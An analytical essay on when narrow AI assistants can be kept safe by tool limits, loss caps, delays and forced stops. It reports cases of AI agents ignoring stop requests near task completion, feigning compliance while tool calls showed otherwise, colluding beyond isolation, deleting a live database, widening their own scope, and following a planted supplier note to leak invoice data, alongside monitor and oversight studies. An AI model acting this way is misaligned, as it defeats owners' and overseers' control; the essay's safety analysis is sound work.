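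Drexler responds to worries about general models by arguing that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task. Gemini's result supports this, since the same product became much narrower when it lost one tool. A model that knows how to erase a disk cannot do so if it can only move messages between folders. This argument holds for an email assistant with three mail functions, but not for most coding assistants, because running commands is part of their job.

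### Permitted actions that add up to harm

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a company's invoices and is allowed to send the auditor only the totals. A malicious note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The request breaks the owner's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

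They propose a monitor outside the model that records where each file came from. When an agent builds a new file *z* from files *z*₁ to *zₖ*, the monitor gives it the combined history of them all:

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The report therefore stays linked to the raw invoices however many times the agent copies it. This addresses a weakness in Muruaga's list of forbidden pairs, which an attacker could get around by copying a file's contents into another document. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 attempted violations. When it could also block actions, one agent's rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

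Even 5% is too high if a single failure could be disastrous. But the argument for narrow assistants requires only a cap on the total harm, and some harms are easy to cap. Dana's assistant cannot pay out more than $3,000 in March, whatever goes wrong. The harm from a leak has no such cap, because one email can contain every customer's records and nobody can recall it. An assistant that reads secrets should therefore have no way to write to outsiders, or should need a person's approval for each message.

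How well a cap works also depends on who sets it. In an early sample of 94 people, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that those who wrote their own rules blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed the agent's actions as they came up. This is a good reason for builders to supply strict limits by default, especially since they know which few actions a narrow assistant needs.

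### Many limited assistants together

Even when each assistant has a spending limit, their combined losses can be large. If 10,000 bakeries use the same bill-paying assistant, each with a $3,000 limit, a fraudulent invoice that fools the model could cost them up to $30 million in total without any assistant exceeding its limit.

Groups of agents can also gain abilities that their members lack. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of the agents involved could have produced alone. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and a fourth combines the results. The researchers suggest that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of this kind, perhaps without a clear moment of arrival, and that it would be hard to say who was responsible for what the network did.

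In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated pooled their work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Drexler argues that builders can prevent AI systems from colluding. Collusion becomes harder when the systems are numerous and diverse, when they lack information about each other's actions, and when a single defector can spoil the plan. However, nearly all current agents rely on three families of models, so they are less diverse than his argument requires. A plan that needs only some of the agents can also survive a few refusals. Drexler himself warns that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

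A simpler safeguard is to give a narrow assistant no means of contacting other agents. This prevents deliberate cooperation, but assistants acting separately can still have a combined effect on the world. The essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Google Maps only displays routes, yet so many drivers follow them that traffic changes and can get worse.

Full corrigibility would not solve this problem either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "alignment does not compose", meaning that agents that behave well individually can still cause harm as a group. Someone who can see the whole group, such as a bank or the assistants' developer, has to monitor the combined effects.

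### Stopping in time

For a person to prevent irreversible harm, the following has to be true:

time until the harm is irreversible > time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

Software can easily act too fast for a person to interrupt it. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's actions. The median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of earlier steps. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. The volunteers were also already looking at the request, so they did not have to notice the problem first.

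Their decisions were often wrong as well. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt and 32.5% with the log. A display that summarized the combined effect of the agent's steps lowered this to 24.2%, although the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

Gwern argues that competition will make the problem worse because companies have a strong incentive to remove human reviewers. If human review takes a fraction *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. When review takes half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Gwern gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that could not involve many people in its trading process, which made it hard to intervene before losses mounted.

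A builder can respond by giving people more time to undo harm, as Railway did when it began holding deleted volumes for 48 hours. If Dana checks her payments every evening and her bank holds each one for 36 hours, she always has at least 12 hours to cancel a payment after first seeing it. The delay hardly matters to her because her bills aren't due for weeks. Gwern's argument is much stronger for trading, where a delay would defeat the purpose. Steering can't be delayed either, so driver-assistance systems need automatic limits that work before the driver reacts.

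### Reasons to keep going

Given Drexler's point about bounded tasks, a narrow assistant is less likely to try to survive for its own sake, but it still has a reason to continue until its task is done. Drexler cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's observation that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. This is why Yudkowsky wants tasks that an AI can finish with limited effort, so that more effort does not keep improving its score. Even then, an assistant that gets credit only for finished work has a reason to ignore a stop request when it is nearly done.

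Some of the results from Biyani and colleagues fit this pattern, which does not require a wish to survive. While fixing software bugs, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply with 1.6% of stop requests near the start of the recorded work and 6.1% near the end. Replies that described the work as nearly finished also became more common towards the end.

The argument for narrow assistants still holds against this objection if the assistant cannot act on its reason to continue. The harness can then end the run regardless of the model's preference for finishing. An owner can also check an email assistant's abilities by listing its tools, which is far easier than finding out what preferences it learned in training. This check is much less reliable for a coding assistant that can run any command, because the assistant might find a way around the stop that nobody knew about.

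Limited ability may also weaken the reason to resist. Paul Christiano makes a related point in a comment on *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a 2022 post by Yudkowsky. He compares four ways an AI could respond when someone asks it to turn off:

- It turns off and also shuts down the other systems it started.
- It turns off but leaves those systems running.
- It tries to avoid a bad rating for staying on, but fails.
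- It overpowers the person, who can then no longer give it a bad rating.

A person would rate each of the first three responses worse than the one before, so training on those ratings should favour a clean shutdown. Only the last response avoids the penalty, and a narrow assistant should be unable to carry it out. But this works only if people notice the failed attempts. In the SurvAIval tests, many agents appeared to comply in conversation while their tool calls showed otherwise, so raters need to see the record of an assistant's actions.

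### Whether every assistant should be fully corrigible

The opposite view is that limits and stops are too fragile unless the model supports correction, for example by reporting a broken stop button. Arbital's *Limited AGI* suggests that limiting an AI's powers may be part of corrigibility, because an agent that built an imperfect helper would want to limit it. Developers also have a practical reason to make the underlying model corrigible, because it may run in thousands of products and they cannot count on all of them having good limits.

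These are good reasons for developers to work on corrigibility. Requiring full corrigibility of every assistant is harder to justify, partly because some versions would have the assistant constantly ask for approval, which causes approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five.

Real incidents show a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run a setup script may look routine even though the script could do anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that attackers may deliberately wear reviewers down.

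Defenders of corrigibility can reply that only some versions, such as Nayebi's, put waiting for approval first. An assistant can accept correction without asking about every step. Karnofsky sensibly suggested reducing the questions by dropping a particular review step once experience in that domain has shown that the assistant handles it well.

Another difficulty is that a corrigible assistant may serve a harmful principal. Arbital warns that users of an AI that carries out their orders will be tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it. Suppose a company's bookkeeper tells the bill-paying assistant to add his own account to the list of suppliers. If the assistant treats him as its principal and accepts every change he makes to its instructions, it will help him steal. A limit that only the owner can change would stop him, even if the assistant accepted his instructions.

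Corrigibility does not have to mean obedience. A model that follows Anthropic's constitution could refuse to help the bookkeeper commit fraud, but it would have to recognize the fraud first. The owner's limit would work even if the model didn't recognize it. If the owner is committing the fraud, someone else, such as the bank, has to set the limit.

Usefulness is a third concern. In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano objects to an AI that needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. The demand on people could grow exponentially if each decision involves consulting other AI systems that also need human decisions. Christiano would instead have the AI predict what the person would say and consult them only occasionally. Yudkowsky replies that predicting people's wishes that well is probably much harder than doing a small task with few side effects and reporting the large ones.

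Yudkowsky's approach seems better for a narrow assistant. Paying bills involves few decisions that depend on other decisions, so asking Dana about the unusual ones takes little of her time. Predicting her answers would spare her a few questions a month, but she would have to trust the predictions.

### Which assistants qualify, and what would change that

The argument holds for assistants with a short list of tools, a firm cap on losses, a forced stop and enough delay before anything becomes irreversible. An assistant that sorts mail into folders but cannot send or permanently delete it qualifies easily. A translator that only returns text to its user also qualifies easily, provided that people check important translations before acting on them. Dana's bill-paying assistant qualifies if her bank holds payments long enough for her to cancel them.

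Interruption and limits are not enough for a coding assistant that can run any command on a computer with access to a live database, or for an assistant that reads confidential files and can email anyone. Both need tighter restrictions, or much better evidence that the model will cooperate with correction. Interruption and limits are only partly enough for driver assistance, because its steering limits are strong but its safety still depends on an attentive driver.

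An assistant that qualifies today can stop qualifying when its job grows. Longer tasks give it more chances to fail. If each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in *n* actions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 2% for 20 actions and 63% for 1,000. Longer tasks also make it harder for a reviewer to see how an early step affects a later one. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the improved display.

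Adding even one broader tool can invalidate the argument that interruption and limits are enough. If the mail-sorting assistant gains permission to send messages, the harm it can do no longer has a clear limit. Letting it run commands would be worse, because that could restore most of the powers the builder had removed.

Delegation can weaken both an assistant's limits and the ability to interrupt it. Chen and colleagues distinguish a helper that can act alone from one whose approval the assistant needs. Only the second adds a check. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a helper had as much authority as the assistant that started it, so each new helper was another agent that could cause the same harm. Gemini CLI offers an investigator helper with far less authority than the main assistant, which shows that a helper doesn't have to receive all of the assistant's authority. Interruption and limits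 can still be enough if each helper is narrower than its parent, draws on the same budget and stops when the parent stops.

Assistants that learn from experience can exceed their original limits without anyone deciding to widen them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a series of changes can widen an agent's scope or authority even when each change passes review. It cites a test of 21 agent configurations that built up their own skills. All 21 produced unsafe material, and 15 still caused harm in a new session. An owner who lets an assistant learn should therefore compare it regularly with the limits she first approved, because checking each change only against the previous version could miss the gradual widening.
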